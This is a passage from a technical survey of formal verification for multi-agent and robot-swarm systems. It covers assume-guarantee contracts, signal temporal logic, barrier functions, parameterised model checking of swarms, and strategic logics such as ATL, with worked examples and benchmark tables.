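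If the calls and the bad weather never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The trucks can take turns in the storm and score 1/2 each, or one truck can answer every call and score 0 while the other stays at base and scores 1. An ordinary contract cannot express this choice. Dewes and Dimitrova's contracts list the permitted ways to split each total, and include assumptions and guarantees that coordinate the agents, for instance by having the trucks alternate.

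They proved that any team satisfying such a contract gets the best score its environment allows, and that every team achieving this satisfies some contract of this kind. The second result is weaker than it sounds because its proof writes each agent's entire implementation into the contract, so the contract may be no simpler than the team.

Dewes and Dimitrova tested six systems on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and stopped any check after 30 minutes. The "whole team" column shows how long it took to check the combined system directly, and the last column shows how long it took to recheck after one agent changed.

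| System | Agents | With contracts | Whole team | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 s | over 30 min | 24 s |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 s | over 30 min | 10 s |
| Shared tasks, large | 6 | 156 s | 289 s | 13 s |
| Shared tasks, small | 4 | 50 s | 34 s | 4 s |
| Helping robots, large | 5 | 15.7 s | 9.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Helping robots, small | 3 | 1.5 s | 1.3 s | 0.2 s |

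Contracts were faster for the three systems whose full specification had an automaton with more than 500 states, and slower for the three with smaller automata. The number of agents explains the difference less well, since both systems on which verification timed out have only three agents. Rechecking a single agent was quick for all six systems.

These times don't include the work of writing the contracts, which the user has to do. If a check fails, the user also has to find out whether the team or the contract is at fault. Because the team must do as well as possible, relaxing a requirement can make an old contract wrong. For example, if truck 1 is no longer penalised for travelling in bad weather, a contract that sends truck 2 into the storm is no longer optimal.

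### Signal temporal logic

LTL describes behaviour as a sequence of steps, using propositions that are either true or false. For vehicles, tanks and heaters, engineers usually want to state limits on continuous quantities and deadlines in seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses these by replacing atomic propositions with inequalities of the form p(x) ≥ 0 and attaching a time interval to each temporal operator. G[0,4] φ requires φ to hold throughout the next four seconds, and F[2,4] φ requires it to hold at some moment between two and four seconds from now.

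Each formula also has a robustness value, which measures how comfortably a signal satisfies it:

- For an inequality p(x) ≥ 0, the value is p(x).
- For ¬φ, it is minus the value of φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two values.
- For G, it is the smallest value of φ in the interval, and for F the largest.

A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it does not. As an example, suppose two robots must stay at least 2 metres apart for four seconds, and robot 1 must come within 1 metre of its charger at some point between seconds 2 and 4. A sensor takes one reading per second:

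| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the robots (m) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Robot 1's distance from its charger (m) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The robots come closest at second 2, when they have 0.4 metres to spare, so the first requirement has robustness 0.4. For the charger, the margins at seconds 2, 3 and 4 are −1.2, −0.3 and 0.6, so the second requirement has robustness 0.6, the largest of these. The whole formula has robustness 0.4, the smaller of the two. Every distance in the table could be wrong by 0.3 metres and the robots would still satisfy the formula. If robot 1 had to reach the charger by second 3, the robustness would be −0.3 and the robots would violate the formula.

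If a planner finds a plan with robustness 0.4 and can show that disturbances will reduce that robustness by less than 0.4, the real run will also satisfy the formula.

### Which agents should plan together?

An agent that knows nothing about its neighbours' plans must allow for every input they might apply. Agents can reduce this uncertainty by forming a coalition, which plans jointly and makes assumptions only about outsiders. The theorem of Kanno and colleagues also holds for coalitions, but some ways of grouping the agents create a cycle where there was none.

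Suppose four agents form a ring in which each affects the next. Agent 2 makes an assumption that agent 1 could break, and agent 4 makes one that agent 3 could break. The graph has two arrows, 1 → 2 and 3 → 4, and no cycle. If agents 2 and 3 form one coalition and agents 4 and 1 form another, the same two arrows create a cycle between the coalitions, and the contracts no longer imply the specification.

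Kanno and colleagues proved that, if inclusion holds for the single agents, the contracts are correct for every grouping exactly when no grouping can set two arrows against each other like this. A simple way to ensure this is to let only one agent make assumptions that others could break, or to let all such assumptions concern only one agent. In a one-way ring, no weaker condition is enough. Under this restriction, engineers can regroup the agents freely without proving correctness again. Earlier methods that designed contracts and controllers together had to solve one large optimisation problem over the whole network, and solve it again after each regrouping.

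The freedom to regroup matters because small groups have to be more cautious. Kanno and colleagues simulated a ring of 12 agents, each with an upper tank, a lower tank and a pump. Each pump feeds its own agent's upper tank and the next agent's, and each upper tank responds about 1.6 times as strongly to the neighbour's pump as to its own agent's. Four agents had a loose formula:

G[0,300](−8 ≤ upper ≤ 8)  ∧  F[0,200] G[0,100](−4 ≤ lower)

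Here "upper" and "lower" are the water levels relative to their equilibrium. The upper level must stay within 8 of equilibrium for 300 seconds, and the lower level must stay at −4 or above for a 100-second stretch that starts within the first 200 seconds. The other eight agents had a strict version with limits of 5 and −1.

Each coalition computed a plan, and feedback control kept the real levels inside a tube around it. The robustness values below are the planned robustness minus the largest reduction that deviations within the tube could cause. A negative value therefore means that the coalition could not guarantee its formula.

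| Grouping | Lowest robustness | Longest planning time | Failed coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 single agents | −2.18 | 0.34 s | 8 |
| 3 coalitions of 4 | −1.76 | 5.28 s | 1 |
| 2 coalitions of 6 | 1.24 | 27.28 s | 0 |
| All 12 together | 2.83 | 161.89 s | 0 |
| Coalitions of 4, 2, 3 and 3 | 0.82 | 5.44 s | 0 |

When every agent planned alone, all eight agents with strict formulas failed, because the neighbour's pump could push their levels too far. Planning for the whole ring gave the largest margin but took almost 500 times as long. The uneven grouping in the last row worked because Kanno and colleagues drew its boundaries so that the agent exposed to an outside pump always had a loose formula. This grouping was about 30 times faster than planning for the whole ring, but its margin was much smaller.

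It also helped agent 1 to assume that agent 12 would keep to its own specification. Agent 12's pump could run at up to 1.5 volts either side of its equilibrium setting, but its specification limited it to 1 volt. Agent 1 failed when it allowed for the full 1.5 volts and succeeded when it assumed the 1-volt limit. The planning method needs linear dynamics, although the theorem about contracts does not. Members of a coalition also have to share their models, formulas and starting states.

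### Contracts in continuous time

Continuous time has no next step for a guarantee to cover, so in *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas require each guarantee to hold for a fixed time δ > 0 longer than its assumption. They prove that ordinary contracts are enough if the physical influences between groups of agents form no cycle, and that contracts with this extra time also work when there are cycles. In both cases, each agent's guarantee must imply what its neighbours assume about it.

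The extension δ has to be the same at all times. If it could shrink, the successive extensions might last ½ second, ¼ second, ⅛ second and so on, and the proof would never cover more than the first second.

Their controller keeps the robustness of each task inside a funnel that narrows over time. To meet a deadline, the designer makes the funnel's lower edge rise above zero before it arrives. The controller pushes harder as the robustness nears either edge. The controller is an explicit formula, so the system doesn't have to solve a planning problem while it runs.

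Liu and colleagues simulated a circular building with 1,000 heated rooms, where each room exchanges heat with the two next to it. Alternate rooms had to reach similar temperatures and keep them similar for a set period, and four of the rooms had specific targets of 23 or 29 °C. Each control computation took less than 0.1 milliseconds on average, and the four rooms whose results they plotted all met their tasks. In a second simulation, five mobile robots had to reach or follow targets within 40 minutes and then hold their positions for 20.

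The method gives up generality for this speed. It covers only "always", "eventually" and "eventually always" tasks, and it assumes that inputs can be as large as necessary. The robustness function must also be concave, so that the controller cannot get stuck at a local optimum. "Stay within 5 metres of robot 2" meets this condition, but "stay at least 5 metres from robot 2" does not. The model of the five robots includes a coupling term meant to prevent collisions, but their tasks do not include a minimum distance, so the proof does not guarantee one.

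### Controllers that estimate other agents' states

Liu and colleagues also assume that any two agents with a joint task can communicate directly. *Observer-based Control of Multi-agent Systems under STL Specifications* (Zaccherini, Liu and Dimarogonas, 2026) drops this assumption. An agent that has no direct link to a partner estimates the partner's state using an observer, a program that compares the agent's estimate with those of the agents it can contact. Agents in direct contact with the partner supply its true state, and this information spreads through the network one link at a time.

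The designer chooses in advance a limit on the estimation error, which may change over time, and the observer keeps the error below that limit. The controller then uses a robustness value that allows for the worst error within the limit. Suppose two robots on a line must stay within 3 metres of each other, and robot 1's estimate of robot 2's position is wrong by less than 0.5 metres. If robot 1 keeps the estimated distance at or below 2.5 metres, the real distance stays below 3 metres.

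The estimates make the controller more cautious, and if the error limit is large compared with the task's margin, the controller may be unable to satisfy the task. The alternative is to rewrite the task so that it involves only agents in direct contact, but that requires solving an optimisation problem and relying on a particular path through the network. Zaccherini and colleagues support their method with a proof and a simulation. They assume that the communication network is connected and fixed, and that outside disturbances are bounded.

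### Barrier functions for collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is the standard example of a requirement that concerns two agents at once. One solution is to reserve space for each robot in advance. *Symbolic Reach-Avoid Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2021) does this with a central planner that computes a joint route with a safety margin around it. A local controller then keeps each robot inside its own tube of reserved space despite disturbances such as wind. The robots' guarantees are unconditional, so there is no circularity, and the robots don't need to sense each other.

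In one example, an overhead crane and a vehicle had to pass each other. Planning took less than a second and computing the local controllers took about 10 minutes, but a synthesis tool applied to the whole system timed out with 1.5 terabytes of memory. The drawback is that a robot cannot use space reserved for another, even when that space is empty.

Control barrier functions let the robots respond to where the others really are. A barrier function B is zero or positive in exactly the safe states. Sundarsingh, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems*, define one for each pair of robots as their distance minus the required minimum d:

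Bᵢⱼ(x) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − d

If x is the current state and x′ the next, every move has to satisfy

B(x′) − B(x) ≥ −γB(x),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Rearranged, this is B(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)B(x). If B starts at zero or above, it therefore stays there, and the robots never come closer than d. The condition "B ≥ 0" is an invariant, like the one in the safety proof for the bridge. (Here the formula for B is simple enough to write by hand, but a neural network can also learn one.)

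If d = 3 and two robots are 7 units apart, then B = 4. With γ = ¼, B may fall no lower than 3 in one step, so the distance may shrink by at most 1 unit. The inequality limits the robots' combined movement, which neither robot controls alone. A simple way to share this limit is to let each robot move at most half a unit, so that the distance shrinks by at most 1 whatever directions they choose. Each robot has to know the current distance, but not the other's next move.

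The result is conservative in several ways. The inequality rules out some safe moves, such as going from 7 units apart to 5. A larger γ permits more of these moves, and Sundarsingh and colleagues proved that raising γ never removes a permitted move. Fixed shares also leave some of the allowance unused, since robot 1 may move only half a unit even when robot 2 is standing still. Dividing space into grid cells, as many synthesis tools do, requires a further margin. With cells one unit wide, each robot may be half a unit from the centre of its cell in either direction, so the centres have to be 4 units apart to guarantee a distance of 3.

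Barrier functions also prove only safety. Two robots that stop face to face satisfy the inequality forever but never reach their targets. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore plan the robots' moves jointly instead of leaving each robot with a fixed share. They compute a controller for each robot's own task, combine the robots, delete every joint move that violates the inequality, and search the remaining moves for a way to complete all the tasks.

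That final search brings back much of the computation that compositional methods are meant to avoid. In a 10 × 10 area with two obstacles, the method took 32 seconds for two robots, compared with 170 seconds for a direct search of the whole system. For three robots it took almost 24 hours, while the direct search had not finished after four weeks.

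## Can one proof cover any number of agents?

Model checkers and contracts both start from a list of the agents. The operator of a robot swarm may not have one, because robots break down and replacements join. A proof for three robots does not cover four, so parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every number of agents at once.

### One template, many copies

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, describe a swarm with two templates. One describes an agent and the other the environment, with the same parts as in MCMAS. The system S(n) consists of n copies of the agent template and one environment. One action happens at each step, and it can be of three kinds:

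- In an asynchronous action, one agent (or the environment) moves alone.
- In an agent-environment action, one agent and the environment move together.
- In a global-synchronous action, all the agents and the environment move together, which is possible only if every agent's local state allows it.

Agents that take no part stay as they are.

A formula for a swarm of unknown size cannot list the robots, so it uses variables. For example, "no two robots carry the parcel" becomes

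for all i ≠ j: G ¬(carryingᵢ ∧ carryingⱼ).

A formula with m variables is called m-indexed (here m = 2). Because all the agents follow the same template, the result of checking the formula for agents 1 to m also holds for any other choice of m agents. The parameterised model checking problem is to decide whether S(n) satisfies the formula for every n ≥ m.

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that this problem is undecidable in general. The reason is that a large enough team can serve as a computer's memory. Take a program with two counters that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide whether every such program halts. A swarm can run the program as follows:

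- The environment's state records the current instruction.
- The value of counter 1 is the number of agents in a local state called "one", and the value of counter 2 is the number in "two". All other agents are in the state "spare".
- To add one to counter 1, the environment and a spare agent take a joint action that moves the agent to "one". To subtract one, they do the reverse.
- To test whether counter 1 is zero, the swarm takes a global-synchronous action that every state except "one" allows.
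- If the program halts, the environment moves a spare agent to the state "alarm".

A team of n agents can run the program until the team runs out of spare agents. If the program halts, every large enough team can raise the alarm; otherwise, no team can. An algorithm that decided whether all teams avoid the alarm would therefore decide whether the program halts.

The construction needs an action that involves exactly one agent, for counting, and an action that involves all of them, for the zero test. Restricting communication can restore decidability. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) summarise the known results for this family of models in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*. The problem is decidable if agents either move alone or synchronise all at once (the whole team, or everyone with the same template). If a single agent can also synchronise with the environment,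 the existing method depends on finding a cutoff (a team size whose result also holds for all larger teams), and some swarms have no cutoff.

### Replacing the crowd with a set

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method keeps agents 1 to m, which appear in the formula, and replaces all the others with the set of local states they occupy. If the template has k local states, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets (the set cannot be empty), however many agents are replaced. This is a counter abstraction because it records only whether each state has no agents or at least one.

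When one of the other agents moves from state l to state l′, the set can change in two ways:

- In a "grow" move, some other agent stays behind in l, so l remains in the set and l′ joins it.
- In a "shrink" move, the agent was the only one in l, so l′ replaces l.

The set does not show how many agents are in l, so the abstraction always allows both moves. A global-synchronous action replaces every state in the set with its successor.

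As an example, suppose that any number of robots can fetch a single parcel from a shelf. Each robot is idle or carrying, and the parcel is on the shelf or taken. The only action is "take", which requires an idle robot and a parcel on the shelf. To check that no two robots ever carry the parcel, the abstraction keeps robots 1 and 2. It has five reachable states:

| How it arises | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Other robots | Parcel |
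|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | idle | idle | {idle} | shelf |
| Robot 1 takes it | carrying | idle | {idle} | taken |
| Robot 2 takes it | idle | carrying | {idle} | taken |
| Another robot takes it (shrink) | idle | idle | {carrying} | taken |
| Another robot takes it (grow) | idle | idle | {idle, carrying} | taken |

Robots 1 and 2 never both carry the parcel, so the property holds for every team of three or more. (The team of two needs a separate check, which takes three states.)

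The result also holds for a real team because every step the team takes has a matching step in the abstraction. If robot 1 or 2 moves, the abstraction makes the same move. If another robot moves, the matching step is a shrink if that robot was alone in its state and a grow if it was not. Every real run therefore has an abstract counterpart in which robots 1 and 2 pass through the same states. The method accepts only formulas that concern all runs, so if no abstract run violates the formula, no real run does either. The formulas also cannot contain the "next" operator.

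Now add a second action, "put back", which makes a carrying robot idle and returns the parcel to the shelf. The real system is still safe for every n, because the parcel is marked as taken exactly when one robot has it. But the abstraction allows this run:

| Move | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Other robots | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | idle | idle | {idle} | shelf |
| Another robot takes it (grow) | idle | idle | {idle, carrying} | taken |
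| Another robot puts it back (grow) | idle | idle | {idle, carrying} | shelf |
| Robot 1 takes it | carrying | idle | {idle, carrying} | taken |
| Another robot puts it back (shrink) | carrying | idle | {idle} | shelf |
| Robot 2 takes it | carrying | carrying | {idle} | taken |

The mistake happens at the second move. A grow move there means that a second robot was also carrying the parcel and still has it. This is impossible, but the set cannot rule it out. A formula that fails in the abstraction may therefore still hold for every real team.

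### From a failed check to a cutoff

To find out whether a failure is real, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a team size c at which the real team can do everything the abstraction can. They compare S(c) with the abstraction that keeps c − 1 agents. Whenever one of the agents in the formula can act in the abstraction, possibly after some moves by other agents, the same agent must be able to take the same action in S(c). If S(c) passes this simulation test, c is a cutoff, because verdicts carry over in both directions:

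- The abstraction covers every larger team, and S(c) covers the abstraction. If S(c) satisfies the formula, so does every larger team.
- A larger team can repeat any run of S(c) while its extra agents do nothing. If S(c) violates the formula, so does every larger team.

Global-synchronous actions complicate the second point because an extra agent that stays idle in a state where the action is impossible would block every other agent from performing it. The test therefore also requires that any extra agent can first reach a state that allows the action.

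The full procedure checks the abstraction first and stops if the formula holds. Otherwise it tries c = m + 1, m + 2 and so on until a team passes the simulation test, and then model-checks every team size from m to c. In the parcel example with only "take", a team of three passes. With "put back", no team can pass, because the abstraction contains a run that no real team has, so the procedure would never stop.

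### The Alpha algorithm

Kouvaros and Lomuscio built the procedure into MCMAS-P, a version of MCMAS for parameterised systems, and tried it on Alpha, the swarm algorithm whose three-robot version other researchers had checked in NuSMV. In Alpha, a robot counts as connected if at least α robots are within wireless range. It is always in one of two modes, and its behaviour depends on the mode and on whether it is connected:

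| Mode | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | keep going | turn round and switch to coherence |
| Coherence | turn 90° at random and switch to forward | keep going |

The property was that each robot knows it will be connected infinitely often. A robot knows something if it is true in every reachable global state that fits the robot's local state. The robots moved on a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round at the edges, with a wireless range of one cell and α = 2. They all started in the same cell and each chose a direction.

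The property failed in the abstraction, so the tool searched for a cutoff. It took about 9 minutes to establish a cutoff of 3, and checking three robots took another 15 seconds. The property held for two robots but failed for three, so it also fails for every larger swarm. Checking larger swarms directly would not have proved this for every size, and it soon became impractical: five robots took 197 seconds, and the check of seven timed out.

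The counterexample is simple enough to extend to larger swarms by hand. Two robots go east and the third goes west. The two stay connected and keep going. (When α = 2, they count as connected only if each robot counts itself.) The third is alone, so it turns round and follows them east, always two cells behind. In a larger swarm, the extra robots can go east with the first two, and the third still never catches up.

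This verdict concerns the worst case. If the robots choose among the four directions independently and with equal probability, the chance that exactly one robot heads the opposite way from all the others is 19% with three robots but only 0.004% with ten. The swarm might split in other ways too, and calculating the overall risk requires a probabilistic model.

### Properties that appear only in large swarms

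Some properties are expected to hold only for large enough teams. For example, three robots may be too few to form a stable cluster, while thirty would succeed. Also in 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, defined an emergence threshold for a formula φ as a number t such that S(n) satisfies φ for every n ≥ t. Unlike a cutoff, which applies to every formula of a given class, a threshold is specific to one formula. The property may also hold for some teams smaller than t.

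Their procedure can always determine whether a threshold exists, because the new model rules out the counting that made the general problem undecidable. All the robots move at once, and each robot's next state depends on which actions its neighbours take but not on how many neighbours take them. The environment is limited in the same way. A larger swarm can therefore reproduce whatever a smaller one does, since an extra robot can copy one that is already there. Beyond some size, adding more robots cannot change whether φ holds.

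To find such a size, the procedure builds an abstraction much like the earlier one and unfolds its runs into a tree. It cuts off each branch after a cycle has repeated a number of times that depends on how deeply the formula nests its temporal operators. It then works out how many robots each branch needs and takes the largest number as the size of the only swarm that has to be checked.

Their example is Beta, another algorithm for keeping a swarm together. A robot has "lost" a neighbour if the neighbour was in range at the previous step but no longer is. The simplified version has three rules:

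1. If fewer than β of the robot's current neighbours can still detect some lost robot, turn round.
2. Otherwise, if the number of neighbours has gone up, turn 90° at random.
3. Otherwise, move forward one cell.

The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others, directly or through a chain of neighbours. On a 5 × 5 grid with β = 0, the calculation gave a size of 16. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, so the property fails for every swarm of 16 or more.

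This result is weaker than the one for Alpha because the procedure had not yet been implemented, and the paper reports no run of a model checker on 16 robots. The choice of β also matters. No count can be less than 0, so if the first rule works as stated, it never applies and the robots never turn back for a lost neighbour. It would not be surprising if such a swarm failed to stay together.

### How many faulty robots can a swarm tolerate?

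Designers often choose swarms because they expect a swarm to survive the failure of some robots. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) turns this into a parameterised problem. It adds a second template for faulty robots, which can do everything a normal robot does but may also go wrong at any step, for example when a variable sticks at its current value or jumps to a wrong one. To make one robot in λ faulty, the environment admits λ − 1 normal robots and then a faulty one, and repeats this until the team is complete. The usual methods can then check all team sizes.

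For Alpha, again on a 5 × 5 grid, they considered faults in direction, in detecting neighbours and in switching modes. The normal robots still satisfied the connectivity property when one robot in four was faulty, but not when one in three was.

Alpha passes with faulty robots even though it had failed without any, probably because of how the robots start. In the 2017 model they begin connected and collectively face every direction, which rules out the run in which one robot goes west and all the others go east.

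A year later, *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano) presented an algorithm that computes the critical share of faulty robots directly. It works like an ordinary model checker, but labels each global state with the smallest share of robots that must have malfunctioned for the property to fail. It repeats this for each team size up to a cutoff.

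| Model | Property | Cutoff | Share of faulty agents that breaks it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains sharing a tunnel | a train in the tunnel knows that no other train is there | 3 | 33% | 1 s |
| Robots moving an object together | normal robots always head for the target | 2 | 50% | 16 s |
| Alpha (direction faults only) | normal robots know they will be connected infinitely often | 4 | 33% | 986 s |

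Trying the possible shares one at a time took 1, 36 and 1,980 seconds, so the new algorithm was about twice as fast on the two larger models. The paper, however, describes it as an order of magnitude faster.

The reported percentages are imprecise, because the theorem guarantees the property only when the share of faulty agents is below the reported figure minus 1/d, where d is a precision the user chooses. Kouvaros and colleagues set d equal to the cutoff. For the robots moving an object, this gives 50% − 50% = 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The largest team examined had two robots, so one faulty robot is already half the team. The tunnel model has the same problem, and for Alpha the guarantee covers only shares below about 8%. The 2017 result for Alpha, one faulty robot in four, is therefore more useful.

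### Searching backwards from the bad states

Felli and colleagues describe the bad states with a formula about unnamed agents, such as "two robots are both carrying", rather than using a cutoff or a set of occupied states. Such a formula covers infinitely many global states across all team sizes. They then search backwards from the bad states, as a model checker does for a fixed team, but use formulas instead of sets of states. In each round, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula about data such as numbers or arrays has a solution) checks whether the search has reached an initial state or stopped finding new states.

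This search settles the parcel example with "put back", which the abstraction could not:

1. The bad states are those in which two robots are carrying.
2. One step earlier, the only new possibility is that one robot is carrying, another is idle, and the parcel is nevertheless on the shelf.
3. The only step that could lead there is a "put back" by a different robot. Two robots would then have been carrying just before it, and the search has already covered those states.

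The search stops when it finds no new states. No robot is carrying at the start, so the initial state is not among those found, and the system is therefore safe for any number of robots.

If only some of the agents have to act at each step, the method is sound and finds every real violation. It also always terminates if no condition compares the variables of two agents, so "robots 1 and 2 are both at A" is allowed but "robot 1 is wherever robot 2 is" is not. If every agent that can act must do so, the model needs conditions about all agents at once. A "safe" result is still reliable in that case, but an "unsafe" result may rest on a run in which the search stops accounting for some agents.

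The method handles only safety properties, not liveness or knowledge. In the main example, an unknown number of robots approach a target by two routes, and a defender can block one route at a time. On a 2015 laptop, the checker took 2.7 seconds to find a run in which the robots use the open route. Adding more kinds of robot took much more computation, and with four agent templates the checker called the solver four million times.

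### Robots on a ring of any size

The size of the space can be a parameter too. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) fixes the number of robots and lets the number of places on a ring vary. Each robot sees where the others are, works out its next move and then makes it. It has no memory of earlier rounds and cannot tell clockwise from anticlockwise. The task is to determine whether the robots can ever reach a bad configuration, such as a collision, from one that is not bad.

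If all the robots move in lockstep, it is decidable whether they avoid collisions on rings of every size, and the proof is short. Suppose some run ends in its first collision. The configuration just before it was collision-free, so it was also a permitted starting point. It is therefore enough to check one step from every collision-free configuration. One arithmetic formula, with the size of the ring as a variable, can express this check for all rings at once. The same argument works if any subset of the robots may act in each round, as long as those that act look and move together.

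If the robots are asynchronous, the problem is undecidable. A robot may look, wait for any length of time and then move according to what it saw, so whether a configuration is dangerous may depend on something that happened long before. The proof uses 42 robots and stores a program's counters in the distances between some of them. One robot looks when the program starts but delays its move. Another looks when the program halts, and then both move to the same place, so they collide if and only if the program halts.

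Asynchronous safety becomes decidable again if the algorithm never calls for more than one robot to move at a time, because the timing then makes no difference. A solver can check whether an algorithm has this property. The lockstep result depends on allowing every possible starting configuration. Sangnier and colleagues report that if the starting configuration is given, safety is undecidable in lockstep as well. Whether the robots always reach a goal is undecidable under any timing.

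They applied the lockstep method to a published algorithm in which robots keep visiting every place on the ring without colliding. The solver proved that three robots never collide on any ring of more than 10 places. They also tested versions for larger groups, each on a ring with five more places than robots. The version for 6 robots was safe, but the solver found previously unknown bugs in those for 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12.

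### What has to stay fixed

These proofs cover any number of agents only because the models are simple in other ways. Each agent must be a copy of a template. A model can have several templates, but a robot that behaves differently from the rest needs its own, and a robot that perceives the world through a neural network does not fit a small finite template. The models must also limit how agents interact, as the counter program shows.

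The treatment of space is the most artificial part of these models. The Alpha and Beta results apply to a 5 × 5 grid with no edges, and a different grid needs a new check. The models also let any number of robots share a cell, because otherwise the grid could hold at most 25 robots and the proof could not cover swarms of any size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore left collision avoidance out of their model of Alpha. They write that their method cannot handle it because the method assumes a finite environment. The ring model can express collisions, but only for a fixed number of robots.

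## What does partial observation do to verification?

Agents in a decentralised team rarely see the whole global state. A robot's camera may cover only its own end of the bridge, for example, or the robot may have no way of detecting the other one. As long as the controllers are already written and each has finitely many states, this adds no undecidability. A robot that cannot see something has a controller that ignores that part of the global state, but the model checker still has access to all of it, and the team is still one finite model. Memory changes nothing here, because whatever a controller remembers becomes part of its local state. (It does add to state explosion, since each bit of memory can double the number of local states.)

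Partial observation makes verification difficult when nobody has written the controllers yet and the question is whether a group of agents has any strategy that enforces the specification. The answer depends on what each agent can see and remember, and in the most general setting no algorithm can find the answer in every case.

### What a robot knows

Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent if it observes the same thing in both. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, use this relation to define several kinds of knowledge. In a reachable global state s:

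- Kᵢ φ ("agent i knows φ") holds if φ is true in every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from s.
- D_A φ ("the group A has distributed knowledge of φ") holds if φ is true in every reachable state that no member of A can distinguish from s. This is what the members would know if they pooled their observations.
- C_A φ ("φ is common knowledge in A") holds if φ is true in every state at the end of a chain that starts at s, where at least one member of A cannot distinguish each state from the next. Everyone in A then knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

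Suppose the two robots enter the bridge whenever they like and cannot see each other, so that all four combinations of W and B are reachable. In (B,W), robot 1 is alone on the bridge and therefore safe, but it does not know this, because its local state is the same in (B,B). In symbols, ¬B2 is true and K₁ ¬B2 is false. The robots have distributed knowledge that robot 1 is alone, since robot 2 knows that it is waiting, and robot 1 could learn this from a single radio message.

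The turn marker gives robot 1 this knowledge without any message. Suppose each robot sees its own place and the marker, but not the other robot. The only reachable state with robot 1 on the bridge is (B,W,1), so whenever robot 1 is on the bridge, it knows that it is alone there. Robot 2 cannot tell (B,W,1) from (W,W,1), so it does not know whether robot 1 has entered. But robot 2 is waiting in both states, and because both robots can read the marker, no chain leads from these states to one where the marker shows 2. In (B,W,1) it is therefore common knowledge that robot 2 is off the bridge.

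A robot knows something in this sense if its local state, given the model, rules out the alternative, even if the robot never works it out. Anything true in every reachable state is common knowledge, including the safety property G ¬(B1 ∧ B2) once the model checker has proved it. If the real robot 2 sometimes ignored the marker, the model would be wrong, and robot 1 would "know" something false.

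A model checker can evaluate all these operators on a finite model by comparing states, so they don't make verifying fixed controllers undecidable either.

### What a coalition can enforce

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced, replaces CTL's "on every run" with a statement about what agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the coalition A has a joint strategy, one strategy for each member, such that ψ holds on every resulting run, whatever the other agents do. Kurpiewski and colleagues give the examples ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩ G ¬fatality (a driverless taxi can drive so that nobody is ever killed) and ⟨⟨taxi, passenger⟩⟩ F destination (the taxi and its passenger can together ensure that they eventually arrive).

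In ATL, each coalition operator applies to a single temporal operator, such as G or F. The larger logic ATL\* allows any LTL formula after the coalition. The question of whether suitable bridge controllers exist is therefore a question about one ATL\* formula:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ (G ¬(B1 ∧ B2) ∧ GF B1 ∧ GF B2)

### Why strategies must be uniform

Suppose a robot at a junction needs to reach its charger, which is on the left in state L and on the right in state R. The robot cannot observe which state it is in, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end.

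The plan "turn left in L and right in R" reaches the charger from both states, but the robot cannot follow it because it cannot tell L from R. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in states that the agent cannot tell apart. This robot has only two uniform strategies, "turn left" and "turn right", and each fails in one of the two states.

A uniform strategy can still succeed by a lucky guess. If the state happens to be L, "turn left" is uniform and reaches the charger. He and colleagues therefore distinguish two readings of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ. The objective reading requires the strategy to succeed from the actual state, while the subjective reading requires it to succeed from every state that some member of the coalition considers possible. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F charged is objectively true in both L and R, so the robot knows that it has a winning strategy. But it doesn't know which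 strategy that is, so the formula is subjectively false. The subjective reading is the one that matters to an engineer who needs a working controller.

A robot may need memory to reach the charger. Suppose a wrong turn now brings the robot back to the junction, which looks the same as before. A robot without memory repeats its first choice, so in one of the states it circles forever. A robot that remembers its first turn can try the other side next, so it reaches the charger from either state.

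An agent has perfect recall if it remembers all its past observations. Uniformity then requires it to choose the same action after any two histories of equal length in which it observes the same thing at each step.

### How hard is the question?

The table shows the complexity of checking an ATL or ATL\* formula on a model that lists every global state. Each entry except "undecidable" is exact, meaning the problem is among the hardest in its class.

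| | Full observation, no memory | Full observation, perfect recall | Partial observation, no memory | Partial observation, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | P | P | Δ₂P | undecidable |
| ATL\* | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME | PSPACE | undecidable |

Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time. Problems in Δ₂P can be solved in polynomial time by a program that gets instant answers to questions of the form "does a solution exist?", where a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory, but the known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time. The hardest problems in 2EXPTIME take doubly exponential time.

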